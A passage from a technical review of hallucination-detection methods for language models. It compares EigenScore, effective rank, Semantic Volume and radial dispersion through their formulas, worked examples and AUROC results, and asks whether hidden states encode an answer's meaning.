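| 5th | 0.099 | −1.00 | 0.001 | −3 |
| 6th | 0.042 | −1.38 | 0.001 | −3 |
| 7th | 0.025 | −1.60 | 0.001 | −3 |
| 8th to 10th, each | 0.001 | −3 | 0.001 | −3 |
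| **Average (EigenScore)** | | **−1.40** | | **−2.63** |

The threshold for these examples was −1.74, and any higher score marked a suspected hallucination. EigenScore therefore flagged the iron answers but missed the repeated error about the Stanley Cups.

The formula is written without a logarithm base, but only base 10 reproduces the printed scores. An independent implementation, LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.eigenscore*, uses natural logarithms, which change −1.40 and −2.63 to −3.21 and −6.05. This doesn't affect the AUROC, but a threshold set for base 10 can't be reused with natural logarithms. Every example in the paper would then fall below −1.74 and be classified as reliable.

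### Why one eigenvalue stays large

The Stanley Cup answers have an eigenvalue of 5.23, even though ten identical vectors should have eigenvalues of 0.001 and a score of exactly −3. This is because a covariance matrix normally describes how far vectors lie from their average, and identical vectors all equal their average.

The reason is that *J<sub>d</sub>* subtracts the average of a vector's own features, whereas the usual calculation subtracts the average vector of the ten answers. Whatever the answers have in common therefore stays in the matrix. For *K* identical answers, the large eigenvalue is *K* times the squared length of the vector after the subtraction (plus α), and that length is unrelated to disagreement. The purpose of the subtraction is also unclear, since the features are separate coordinates and their average has no obvious meaning.

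The experiments, like the printed formula, must have left the common part in, because the usual centring would have removed the eigenvalue of 5.23. LM-Polygraph also centres each vector over its own features.

The largest eigenvalue has little effect on the score, because the logarithm compresses it and the average gives it a weight of only one tenth. In the first ten examples in the paper's appendix, the largest eigenvalue ranges from 2.09 to 5.23. That difference moves the score by 0.04, while the scores range from −2.63 to −1.05. Ten repetitions of "electors", a correct answer to a question about the Holy Roman Empire, gave a largest eigenvalue of 4.88, and the score was still −2.63. The effect does go in the wrong direction, since agreement tends to increase the largest eigenvalue, which raises the uncertainty score.

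### Different wordings and different meanings

The small eigenvalues matter much more. When the model writes exactly the same text twice, it produces two identical vectors, and each repetition leaves one more eigenvalue at 0.001. The number of eigenvalues above 0.001 therefore can't exceed the number of different wordings. In all of the first ten examples from Chen and colleagues, the two numbers are equal. The iron answers, for instance, have seven wordings and seven eigenvalues above 0.001.

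The scores of these ten examples also follow the number of wordings:

| Subject of the question | Different wordings among ten answers | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|
| Princes of the Holy Roman Empire | 1 | −2.63 |
| Most Stanley Cups | 1 | −2.63 |
| Substitute goods | 2 | −2.40 |
| American independence | 3 | −2.23 |
| Primary motor cortex | 5 | −1.69 |
| "I will not go quietly into the night" | 6 | −1.61 |
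| End of the Latin Mass | 6 | −1.59 |
| Second book in the *Alchemyst* series | 6 | −1.41 |
| Iron absorption | 7 | −1.40 |
| Highway of Heroes | 9 | −1.05 |

EigenScore was right on the questions about American independence and the Highway of Heroes, while SelfCheckGPT failed on both. But counting the different wordings would also have separated the two questions, because the first had three and the second had nine.

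The Latin Mass example suggests that comparing vectors does not solve the problem of answers that differ in wording but not in meaning, although Chen and colleagues write that it does. Nine of the ten answers gave the year 1969 and one gave 1965, but they came in six wordings and scored −1.59. The answers about who said "I will not go quietly into the night" named five different people, also in six wordings, and scored −1.61. EigenScore therefore rated the nearly unanimous answers as slightly more uncertain than the answers that named five people. Discrete semantic entropy with perfect grouping would be 0.33 for the first question and 1.47 for the second. The paper lists both scores as successful detections because the grader had marked the model's answer to each question as wrong.

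Two of the six wordings in the second case, "robert f. kennedy" and "robert f kennedy", differ only by a full stop. This pair probably produces the smallest eigenvalue above the floor, 0.005, which adds 0.07 to the score compared with an exact repetition. The second-largest eigenvalue, 0.588, is more than 100 times as large but adds only 0.28.

Similarity between the vectors also has some effect on the score. The scores for the three questions with six wordings differ by up to 0.20, and a later example with seven eigenvalues above the floor scores only −1.60. We can't tell from these hand-picked examples how often wording affects the score more than meaning does. A baseline that counts distinct texts would be the natural control, but *INSIDE* doesn't include one.

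The balance between wording and meaning also depends on the scale of the vectors relative to α. A covariance is normally an average of products, but the printed formula and LM-Polygraph only sum them. If the published eigenvalues came from averages over the 4,096 features, as standard covariance functions would compute them, the printed formula would make them about 4,000 times larger and leave α unchanged. The iron answers would then score 1.13 and the Stanley Cup answers −2.27, so the gap between them would grow from 1.23 to 3.40. Each additional wording would raise the score far more, whether or not it changed the meaning. Two implementations that both use α = 0.001 could therefore rank the same questions differently.

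### The link to the entropy of a Gaussian

Chen and colleagues justify the formula by a connection with entropy. The counterpart of entropy for continuous quantities is differential entropy. For a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to *d* dimensions, with covariance matrix *C*, it is

$$H = \frac{1}{2}\log\det C + \frac{d}{2}\left(\log 2\pi + 1\right)$$

The second term is the same for every question, so only the log-determinant affects the ranking. If the answer vectors followed a Gaussian distribution with a known covariance, the log-determinant would rank the questions by the entropy of their answers.

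Ten answers are far too few to estimate this covariance. *C* has 4,096 rows and columns, one for each feature, but ten points can differ from their average in at most nine directions. At least 4,087 eigenvalues of the sample version of *C* are therefore zero, which makes the determinant zero and the entropy minus infinity. The constant α makes the entropy finite, but only by assuming a small fixed amount of variation in every direction that the ten answers give no information about.

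That assumption doesn't affect the ranking. With *A* = *J<sub>d</sub>Z*, a standard identity relates the large matrix, with one row per feature, to the ten-by-ten matrix in EigenScore:

$$\det(\alpha I_d + AA^{\top}) = \alpha^{\,d-K}\det(\alpha I_K + A^{\top}A)$$

The factor α<sup>*d*−*K*</sup> is the same for every question, so using the small matrix is valid and saves a lot of computation. But the result describes the spread of ten particular points and is a poor estimate of the entropy of all the answers the model might have given.

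The Gaussian assumption is doubtful because a Gaussian distribution is smooth and has a single centre, while short sampled answers fall on a few separate points, often with several answers on the same point. The entropy formula also measures spread around the average answer, but EigenScore never subtracts that average.

*Semantic Volume* (2025), which also measures uncertainty with a threshold on a log-determinant, contains a derivation for a matrix computed without subtracting the average. As the number of samples grows without limit, this matrix approaches the covariance plus a term for the average, and its log-determinant approaches the covariance's log-determinant plus a shift. Ten samples in thousands of dimensions are far from that limit. The shift also depends on the average and the covariance, which both change from question to question, so it could change the ranking of questions.

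EigenScore can still be useful without the entropy argument. Ignoring α, the determinant of Σ is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the answer vectors (after the subtraction), and this volume shrinks to zero as the vectors line up. The determinant therefore measures spread for any distribution. Experiments are needed to show whether it predicts errors.

### Results on four question-answering datasets

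Chen and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B on four datasets, using 3,610 to 9,960 questions from each. CoQA and SQuAD provide a passage that contains the answer, while NQ and TriviaQA require the model to answer from its own knowledge. For the main results, they counted an answer as correct if the cosine similarity between its sentence embedding and that of the reference answer exceeded 0.9.

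The table compares EigenScore with three baselines, none of which uses a second model. Perplexity here means the average negative log-probability of the tokens in one answer. Length-normalized entropy averages the same quantity over all the sampled answers. Lexical similarity is the average word overlap between the answers, measured by Rouge-L. The figures are AUROC:

| Dataset | Model | Perplexity | Length-normalized entropy | Lexical similarity | EigenScore |
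|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | LLaMA-7B | 0.641 | 0.687 | 0.748 | **0.804** |
| | LLaMA-13B | 0.632 | 0.688 | 0.748 | **0.795** |
| | OPT-6.7B | 0.609 | 0.614 | 0.712 | **0.765** |
| SQuAD | LLaMA-7B | 0.575 | 0.701 | 0.749 | **0.815** |
| | LLaMA-13B | 0.591 | 0.724 | 0.774 | **0.838** |
| | OPT-6.7B | 0.584 | 0.655 | 0.728 | **0.817** |
| NQ | LLaMA-7B | 0.740 | 0.728 | 0.738 | **0.765** |
| | LLaMA-13B | 0.735 | 0.749 | 0.749 | **0.782** |
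| | OPT-6.7B | 0.764 | 0.740 | 0.715 | **0.779** |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA-7B | **0.836** | 0.834 | 0.826 | 0.827 |
| | LLaMA-13B | **0.847** | 0.834 | 0.829 | 0.830 |
| | OPT-6.7B | **0.826** | 0.798 | 0.782 | 0.803 |

EigenScore did best with all three models on CoQA, SQuAD and NQ. Its lead over the strongest baseline was between 0.047 and 0.089 on CoQA and SQuAD, which provide passages, and between 0.015 and 0.033 on NQ. On TriviaQA, perplexity did best with all three models, even though it needs only one answer. The researchers attribute this to TriviaQA's short answers, mostly one or two words, for which token probabilities are already informative. The two datasets where EigenScore's lead was largest have longer answers, but they also provide a passage, and the experiments don't show which difference explains the larger lead.

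The table somewhat exaggerates EigenScore's lead because the EigenScore figures include feature clipping, an extra step that limits extreme values inside the model, and the baseline figures don't. For LLaMA-7B on CoQA, EigenScore leads lexical similarity by 0.056 in the table, by 0.045 if neither method uses clipping, and by 0.038 if both do. With Rouge-L as the grader, the lead in the main results is 0.030.

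EigenScore's accuracy also depends on the number of answers and the temperature. With LLaMA-7B on NQ, accuracy rose with the number of answers up to about 15 and then levelled off. Chen and colleagues recommend 20 answers as the best compromise between accuracy and computation, although their main experiments use ten. EigenScore and lexical similarity both became much less accurate at temperatures above 1.

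### The comparison with second-model methods

The main experiments leave open whether hidden states are better than a second model. Chen and colleagues address this in an appendix, with the same three models on CoQA. They used ten answers per question for OPT-6.7B and five for the LLaMA models, again with the sentence encoder as grader:

| Method | OPT-6.7B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
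| Semantic entropy | 0.631 | 0.649 | 0.653 |
| SentSAR | 0.698 | 0.704 | 0.714 |
| SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore | 0.702 | 0.687 | 0.681 |
| EigenScore | 0.719 | 0.712 | 0.728 |

EigenScore scores highest for every model in this table, but the rows don't all come from the same experiment. The researchers copied the figures for semantic entropy and SentSAR from a 2023 paper by Duan and colleagues, who had developed SentSAR, a method that weights answers by their similarity to the other answers. The competing methods therefore didn't score the same sampled answers, and even small differences in set-up can change the results. For LLaMA-7B on CoQA, EigenScore reached 0.804 in the main results but only 0.712 in this table. Fewer answers may explain part of that drop, but the score for OPT-6.7B also fell, from 0.765 to 0.719, with ten answers in both cases. These changes of 0.05 to 0.09 are about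 as large as EigenScore's lead over semantic entropy (0.06 to 0.09).

The researchers ran SelfCheckGPT themselves, and EigenScore beat it by 0.017 to 0.047. It also scored 0.016 to 0.062 higher on CoQA and NQ with two other models, LLaMA 2 7B and Falcon 7B. But they used only the BERTScore version of SelfCheckGPT. Another version uses an NLI model to check for contradictions, and it would have been a closer test of whether a second model can judge agreement. So the paper shows that EigenScore can beat one similarity-based method, but not that hidden states compare answers better than an NLI model does.

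A later benchmark put these methods on an equal footing. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, gave every sampling method the same five answers per question, from four more recent models. These are the AUROC values averaged over the question-answering datasets, with perplexity for comparison:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
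| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an NLI model | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

EigenScore and semantic entropy were within 0.015 of each other on every model, and both versions of SelfCheckGPT did better than either. Lexical similarity, which EigenScore had clearly beaten in the original experiments, beat it on all four models, though by very little on Qwen3-8B. EigenScore's results also varied by task. It had the highest AUROC of any detector in the benchmark on code generation with Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.72, but on summaries its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.54 for all four models, which is close to guessing.

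These figures don't refute the original results, because the set-up was different. Li and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0 instead of 0.5 and used GPT-4o-mini to grade the answers. For methods that use hidden states, they also average the vectors of all the tokens in an answer by default, whereas EigenScore as published uses only the last token's vector. That change may explain some of the shortfall, but the benchmark gives no reason to expect EigenScore to keep its original lead over lexical similarity on newer models.

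## Do other measures of spread in hidden states work better?

EigenScore takes answer vectors from hidden states and measures their spread with a log-determinant. Several later papers keep the vectors but change the formula. Effective rank, the best-tested replacement on hidden states, raises the average AUROC by less than 0.01. The larger gains come from experiments that also replace the hidden states with vectors from a sentence encoder.

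### Effective rank and von Neumann entropy

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, use a measure that Roy and Vetterli introduced in signal processing in 2007. The answer vectors form the columns of a matrix with singular values σ, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares that add up to 1, and the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

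$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{ER} = \exp\!\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The effective rank is 1 if all the vectors point the same way. It reaches *N* only if the *N* vectors are perpendicular and equally long. An exact repetition contributes a singular value of zero, which has no effect on the entropy, so the formula needs no constant like EigenScore's α.

Von Neumann entropy, which Nikitin and colleagues applied to a graph of NLI labels, can also be computed from vectors. The matrix of cosine similarities, divided by *N*, replaces the heat kernel, and the score is still the entropy of the eigenvalues. Hoche and colleagues compute this kind of entropy from both hidden states and sentence-encoder vectors. If the answers fall into groups, with identical vectors inside each group and perpendicular vectors between groups, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the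 answers, so the score equals discrete semantic entropy.

For vectors of equal length, the only difference between the two scores besides the exponential is that effective rank uses shares of σ, while von Neumann entropy uses shares of σ². This gives weak directions a larger share in effective rank, so it is more sensitive to small differences between answers.

The similarity function also matters. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) computes the entropy from sentence-encoder vectors, using exp(−γ‖*u* − *v*‖²) as the similarity instead of the cosine. It sets γ to 1, while Walha and colleagues used 100 in some of their experiments. Two answers with a cosine similarity of 0.9 get an entropy of 0.30 with γ = 1, but 0.69 with γ = 100, which is the maximum for two answers.

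### Semantic Volume and radial dispersion

*Semantic Volume* keeps the log-determinant but takes its vectors from a sentence encoder, so it is a black-box method. It scales each vector to length 1 and projects the vectors onto a few principal components, the directions in which they vary most. With the projected vectors as the columns of *V*, the score is

$$\text{SV} = \log\det(V^{\top}V + \varepsilon I), \qquad \varepsilon = 10^{-10}$$

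The constant ε serves the same purpose as EigenScore's α but is ten million times smaller. The smallest eigenvalues of the matrix affect the score most, as they do in EigenScore, so the paper's argument that the largest eigenvalue is far greater than ε doesn't show that ε is negligible. With natural logarithms, each exact repetition of an answer contributes −23 to the score, a figure determined entirely by ε. The paper also reports that exact repetitions were rare in its data. This is a better reason to treat ε as negligible, but it wouldn't apply to the short answers in many of the other experiments.

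Radial dispersion measures distance instead of volume. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Distance Is All You Need*, scale the encoder's vectors *u* to length 1 and compute their average, the centroid *ū*. They then add up the distances from it:

$$\text{RDS} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert u_i - \bar{u} \rVert_1$$

The subscript 1 means that the distance between two answers is the sum of the absolute differences in every coordinate. A variant weights each answer by the probability the generating model assigns it. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) uses the same name for the mean of the ordinary Euclidean distances. Neither version has a floor constant, and both give more weight to an answer the further it lies from the others.

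### Four answers under each formula

A toy case shows how the formulas differ. Take four answer vectors of length 1, where agreeing answers have identical vectors and conflicting answers have perpendicular ones. The log-determinant here is EigenScore's, with base-10 logarithms and α = 0.001, and the distance is the Euclidean mean:

| Score | All identical | Split 3 to 1 | Split 2 to 2 | All different |
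|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant | −2.10 | −1.38 | −1.35 | 0.00 |
| Von Neumann entropy | 0 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Effective rank | 1 | 1.93 | 2 | 4 |
| Mean distance from centroid | 0 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

The log-determinant rises by 0.72 when one answer differs from the rest, and by only 0.03 more when the answers split evenly. With the 0.001 floor, it mostly reflects the number of distinct directions and depends little on how the answers are divided among them. Effective rank is similar. Entropy and mean distance distinguish a single differing answer from an even split more clearly.

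The contrast grows with the number of answers. With ten answers, one stray answer moves the log-determinant 87% of the way from its value when all ten agree to its value when they split five-five. The figure is 75% for effective rank, 47% for entropy and 36% for mean distance. If the sampling temperature is high, one stray answer in ten is weak evidence of error, which is a reason to prefer entropy or mean distance. But a real error might also produce only an occasional stray answer, so we can't tell from this toy case which formula predicts errors best.

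The first three rows are computed from an uncentred matrix of inner products. We subtract neither each vector's feature average, as EigenScore does, nor the average answer. If we subtracted the average answer, the vectors in any two-way split would lie on a single line. The entropy would be 0 and the effective rank 1 for both the 3-to-1 and the 2-to-2 split, so these two scores would not reflect the disagreement. Mean distance subtracts the average by definition but does not have this problem.

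Real answer vectors are rarely identical or perpendicular, so it also matters how each score treats answers that are merely close. For two vectors of length 1, this table gives the part of the range between identical and perpendicular that each score has covered at a given similarity:

| Score | Cosine similarity 0.99 | Cosine similarity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant | 38% | 73% |
| Effective rank | 28% | 62% |
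| Mean distance from centroid | 10% | 32% |
| Von Neumann entropy | 5% | 29% |

With two answers per question, all four scores would rank the questions identically and so have the same AUROC. With ten answers, the percentages matter because they determine how much several small differences count relative to one large one. A cluster of slightly different wordings counts as substantial spread in the log-determinant and effective rank but adds little to the entropy.

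### What the effective rank counts

Wang and colleagues' own examples don't support their interpretation of the effective rank as the effective number of semantic categories among the answers. Asked for whom the Temple of Vesta was built, Mistral 7B answered either "Vesta" or "the goddess vesta". Both mean the same thing, but the effective rank was 1.71 because, as with EigenScore, different wordings of one meaning produce different vectors.

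The part that all the answers have in common causes another problem by making the largest singular value very large. The formula divides by the sum of all the singular values, so every other direction then looks small. When Mistral 7B was asked who verbally attacked the baseball commentator Steve Stone, it gave answers with five different wordings, such as "Joe Morgan" and "his boss", and the effective rank was 2.51. When it was asked when the East last won the NBA All-Star Game, the sampled answers named only three years, with 2013 in the majority, but the effective rank was 2.73. Discrete entropy would rank the two questions the other way round. Effective rank doesn't follow the number of meanings here, although the order did no harm because the model's answer was wrong in both cases.

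### One name for several quantities

Nguyen, Gupta and Le's radial-dispersion paper includes a baseline called EigenScore, but defines it as the trace of the covariance matrix, which is the sum of the eigenvalues and equals the average squared distance from the centroid. In *INSIDE*, Chen and colleagues defined EigenScore as the average *logarithm* of the eigenvalues, using a matrix that keeps what the answers have in common. The EigenScore results in the two papers are therefore not comparable.

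The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, while the differential entropy of a Gaussian depends on their product, so the two aren't proportional, although Nguyen, Gupta and Le present them that way. For example, eigenvalues of 1 and 1 have the same sum as 1.9 and 0.1, but their products are 1 and 0.19. The eigenvalues printed in *INSIDE* add up to less for the varied answers about iron (4.87) than for the ten identical answers about the Stanley Cup (5.24), but their average logarithm is much higher for iron. The trace in the radial-dispersion paper avoids this particular reversal because it subtracts the average answer, so identical answers score 0.

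For vectors of length 1, the trace simplifies further, where $\overline{\cos}$ is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of different answers:

$$\text{tr} = 1 - \lVert \bar{u} \rVert^2 = \frac{N-1}{N}\left(1 - \overline{\cos}\right)$$

It therefore ranks questions exactly as the average pairwise similarity would, without any need for eigenvalues.

Hoche and colleagues add to the confusion by crediting the entropy of the similarity matrix to Chen and colleagues, which makes it a third formula attributed to them. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025) uses the name "semantic volume" for a log-determinant computed from a vision-language model's own internal vectors. This is a white-box method close to EigenScore without the averaging, whereas the method published as *Semantic Volume* needs only text.

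Wang and colleagues use the log-determinant for their EigenScore baseline. They report a value of −61.7 for a set of identical answers, which is consistent with summing the natural logarithms of ten eigenvalues, nine of them at the 0.001 floor. That sum ranks questions in the same order as the published average.

### Results on hidden states

The comparison by Wang and colleagues is therefore a fair test of the formula. They sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1.0 from three models and took the last token's hidden state at the middle layer for both scores. An answer counted as correct if its Rouge-L overlap with the reference was at least 0.5. These are the AUROC values averaged over TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ:

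| Method | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 13B Chat | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.764 | 0.755 | 0.777 |
| EigenScore | 0.762 | 0.752 | 0.771 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.759 | 0.747 | 0.775 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.759 | 0.750 | 0.774 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.616 | 0.657 | 0.637 |

Effective rank had a higher AUROC than EigenScore in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, but never by more than 0.009. The average lead was between 0.002 and 0.006. The improvement is consistent enough that it may well be real, although the paper gives no error margins, but it is too small to matter much in practice. Increasing the number of answers from ten to twenty raised effective rank's AUROC by 0.004 to 0.019, usually more than the gain from switching from EigenScore to effective rank.

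Effective rank's lead over EigenScore was wider at extreme temperatures. With Mistral 7B, effective rank averaged 0.677 and EigenScore 0.646 at temperature 0.1, compared with 0.644 and 0.626 at temperature 2.0. Both scores were much less accurate at these temperatures than at moderate ones, and asking the model to judge its own answer worked better than either. Wang and colleagues also tried using the last layer, the last five layers and the middle five. No choice was always best, and adding layers did not reliably improve the results.

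Effective rank was weakest against semantic entropy on SQuAD, where it scored 0.009 lower with Llama 2 13B and 0.003 lower with Mistral 7B. Overall, hidden states and an NLI model performed nearly equally well in this experiment, whichever formula was applied to the hidden states. The hidden-state scores were somewhat faster, taking 9.5 seconds per question, including generating the answers, compared with 11.7 for semantic entropy.

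### Results on external vectors

The evidence for *Semantic Volume* and radial dispersion comes from sentence encoders, so they are second-model methods here. *Semantic Volume* reports tests with answers from Llama-3.2-1B on sets of 5,000 questions, half of which the model had answered wrongly. On TriviaQA, with 20 answers per question, semantic volume had an AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.739 for semantic entropy and 0.733 for lexical similarity. On SQuAD, with 15 answers per question, the figures were 0.688, 0.649 and 0.624.

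These leads are far larger than the gap between effective rank and EigenScore, and they exceed the variation over three repeated runs. But the experiments don't include EigenScore or any other hidden-state score. The encoder, built on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, was also larger than the model that wrote the answers. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the log-determinant is a better formula or the encoder is a better source of vectors.

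Nguyen, Gupta and Le tested four models (Falcon3-7B, Gemma2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B) on two sets of science questions, SciQ and GPQA, and two of arithmetic problems. They sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1 and used a small encoder with 384-dimensional vectors. The averages over the 16 combinations were:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Radial dispersion, weighted by probability | 0.797 |
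| Radial dispersion | 0.789 |
| Radial dispersion with Euclidean distance | 0.782 |
| Trace of the covariance matrix | 0.776 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.697 |

The four dispersion scores use the same encoder vectors, and their AUROCs differ by at most 0.021. Even that gap is uncertain because the paper reports different AUROCs for the trace in different tables. For Falcon3-7B with ten answers, the two values are 0.656 and 0.662 on GPQA, and 0.934 and 0.942 on the SVAMP arithmetic problems.

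The theoretical case for radial dispersion is also weaker than it looks. Nguyen, Gupta and Le argue that the trace saturates when answers form clusters that point in opposite directions. The centroid is then zero and the trace is exactly 1, however the vectors are arranged. But the mean Euclidean distance from the centroid is also exactly 1 in that case, since every vector has length 1. The coordinate-by-coordinate distance can still vary, but only with the position of the vectors relative to the coordinate axes, which has nothing to do with disagreement between the answers. For example, a vector of length 1 contributes 1 if it lies along one of 384 axes and 19.6 if it is spread evenly over all of them.

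### The same formula on both kinds of vector

The radial-dispersion paper also contains a direct swap. Its "EigenScore" row applies the trace to hidden states, and a row called EigenEmbed applies the trace to the encoder's vectors. Gemma2-9B has no hidden-state figures, so the fair comparison covers the other three models:

| Dataset | Trace on hidden states | Trace on encoder vectors |
|---|---|---|
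| GPQA | 0.617 | 0.640 |
| SciQ | 0.593 | 0.745 |
| Arithmetic | 0.695 | 0.849 |
| SVAMP | 0.639 | 0.895 |
| **Average** | **0.636** | **0.782** |

The encoder's vectors did better in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the average gap of 0.146 is many times larger than any gap between formulas. The source of the vectors therefore appears to matter far more than the measure of spread.

But the size of the gap is doubtful. The paper doesn't specify the layer or whether the hidden states were scaled to length 1, as the encoder's vectors were. Without scaling, a few features with very large values could dominate a sum of squared distances. The paper also says the baselines follow their original set-ups, which for EigenScore would mean a log-determinant rather than a trace. The hidden-state row falls 0.07 below semantic entropy on the same 12 combinations, whereas Wang and colleagues found that EigenScore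 and semantic entropy performed equally well. If the hidden-state baseline was poorly configured, that would explain part of the difference.

The number of sampled answers also affects the comparison. With Falcon3-7B on GPQA, the hidden-state score improved from 0.606 with five answers to 0.669 with forty. Radial dispersion scored 0.675 with ten answers and 0.665 with forty, so the encoder's advantage had disappeared by then. On SVAMP, the advantage stayed above 0.2 at every sample size.

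### Tests with images and audio

Two studies from 2026 tried dispersion scores on models that handle more than text. In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) gave 12 vision-language models 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images and sampled ten answers per question. They computed the covariance trace and radial dispersion from a biomedical encoder's vectors. Both scores had AUROCs between about 0.52 and 0.64, and they were within 0.005 of each other on every model. The probability of the chosen option's letter, which requires only one answer, was among the best scores on 11 of the 12 models. Two multiple-choice answers agree whenever they pick the same option, so it is hard to show the value of comparing meanings with an encoder in this setting.

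Ghinassi and colleagues tested questions about audio, images and combinations of the two, with six answers each from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and the open model MiniCPM-o 4.5. On the audio questions, answers that the model repeated more often were more likely to be wrong, so scores based on agreement were misleading. A dispersion score computed from an external encoder's vectors corrected this, but it did no better than chance on questions that combined audio and images.

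## Do hidden states capture what an answer means?

Every score based on hidden states assumes that answers with the same meaning have similar vectors. But a language model is trained to predict the next token of real text, so equivalent answers get similar vectors only to the extent that this helps the prediction. Sentence encoders, by contrast, usually learn from pairs of texts, with an objective that moves the vectors of equivalent texts together and those of other texts apart.

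### What the last token's vector contains

In a generative model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token's vector is the only one that can reflect both the question and the complete answer. This is the argument for using it to represent the answer, as EigenScore does.

But the vector also depends on the final token's position and context. "The capital of France is Paris.", "The capital of France is Madrid." and "It's Paris." all end in a full stop, so the model starts from the same token vector for all three, and attention has to add all other information. The full stops in the first two answers have almost the same position and context, even though the answers conflict. The third answer agrees with the first but is shorter and worded differently, so its full stop has a different position and context.

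The likely continuation also affects the vector, most of all at the final layer, where the model multiplies the vector by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token to get the raw scores for the next token. LLaMA-7B has 32,000 tokens but only 4,096 features per vector. With so many more scores than features, two answers that lead to exactly the same next-token probabilities will normally have the same final vector (after the model's last rescaling step). The most likely token after a finished answer is an end marker or a new line, whether the answer was Paris or Madrid. The final vectors of the two answers can therefore differ only as far as the answers change the next-token probabilities.

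When the model processes later tokens, attention uses the hidden states of earlier tokens from every layer except the last. A middle-layer vector can therefore help predict a token many words ahead, while a final-layer vector only helps predict the next one. This is a reason to expect more of the answer's content in the middle layers, though that content may still have little influence on the distances between vectors.

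### Decoding is easier than measuring distance

The statement that hidden states capture meaning can stand for three different claims:

- A probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, can recover the meaning from the vector.
- Vectors of texts with the same meaning lie closer together than vectors of texts with different meanings, without any training.
- The distance between two answers depends on the one fact that the question asks about and on little else.

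An answer's meaning can be easy to decode from hidden states and still have almost no effect on the distances between them. Suppose one feature out of 4,096 is +1 when the answer is Paris and −1 when it is Madrid, while the other 4,095 are random numbers with variance 1. A probe that uses only that feature is right every time. The squared distance between two vectors averages 8,190 when the answers agree and 8,194 when they conflict, but its standard deviation across pairs is about 181, so it is almost useless for telling whether two answers agree.

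Researchers routinely rely on probes and even use them to compare layers. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) trained probes on every layer of 25 models, using 13 datasets for tasks such as sentiment, news topics, entailment and paraphrase. All the models in this main comparison were small, with 66 to 581 million parameters. In *Beyond Tokens*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two 32-billion-parameter models and trained a small network to predict from hidden states how likely a model is to express a given meaning. The training labels came from an NLI model that grouped sampled texts by meaning, so the network learned that model's standard of equivalence, including its mistakes.

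### Paraphrases against look-alikes

Raw distances are harder to defend. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested them with groups of three texts: an anchor *a*, a paraphrase *p*, and a distractor *q* that shares many of the anchor's words but has a different meaning. For the anchor "a black cat on a white chair", the paraphrase could be "a white chair with a black cat sitting on it" and the distractor "a white cat on a black chair". The model passes if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

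$$d(a,p) < \min\{d(a,q),\ d(p,q)\}$$

The distance *d* is the Euclidean distance between vectors scaled to length 1, which ranks pairs as cosine similarity does. If the distances were random, each of the three would be equally likely to be the smallest, so the model would pass a third of the time. If shared words affect the distances more than shared meaning does, the pass rate can fall below a third.

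The team ran the test on every layer of models from the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. It used two datasets: CounterFact, where the distractor mainly changes a name or other entity, and SugarCrepe++, where it changes an object, an attribute or a relation in a description. Failures occurred at every depth. They were less common in the later layers, but still frequent there on SugarCrepe++.

Training the models to follow instructions helped only partly. The instruction-tuned and original models had similar pass rates up to about the middle layer, after which the tuned models improved faster. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the influence of wording comes mainly from the original next-token training. Their results are consistent with this, but they didn't test it by training a model from scratch with a different objective.

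The distractors were chosen to be difficult, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary sampled answers. But the same difficulty is common in question answering, where two conflicting sentences may differ by only one name.

### Middle or final layers

Chen and colleagues compared layers for EigenScore, using LLaMA-7B on CoQA. Layers close to the middle gave a clearly higher AUROC than the shallow or final ones. They tested only one model on one dataset, but Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Layer by Layer*, where they used each layer's output as a text embedding for 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a standard test collection for sentence encoders. The models included the generative transformers Pythia and Llama 3, as well as Mamba, which has no attention, and BERT, which attends in both directions. On nearly every task, at least one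 intermediate layer beat the final layer. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

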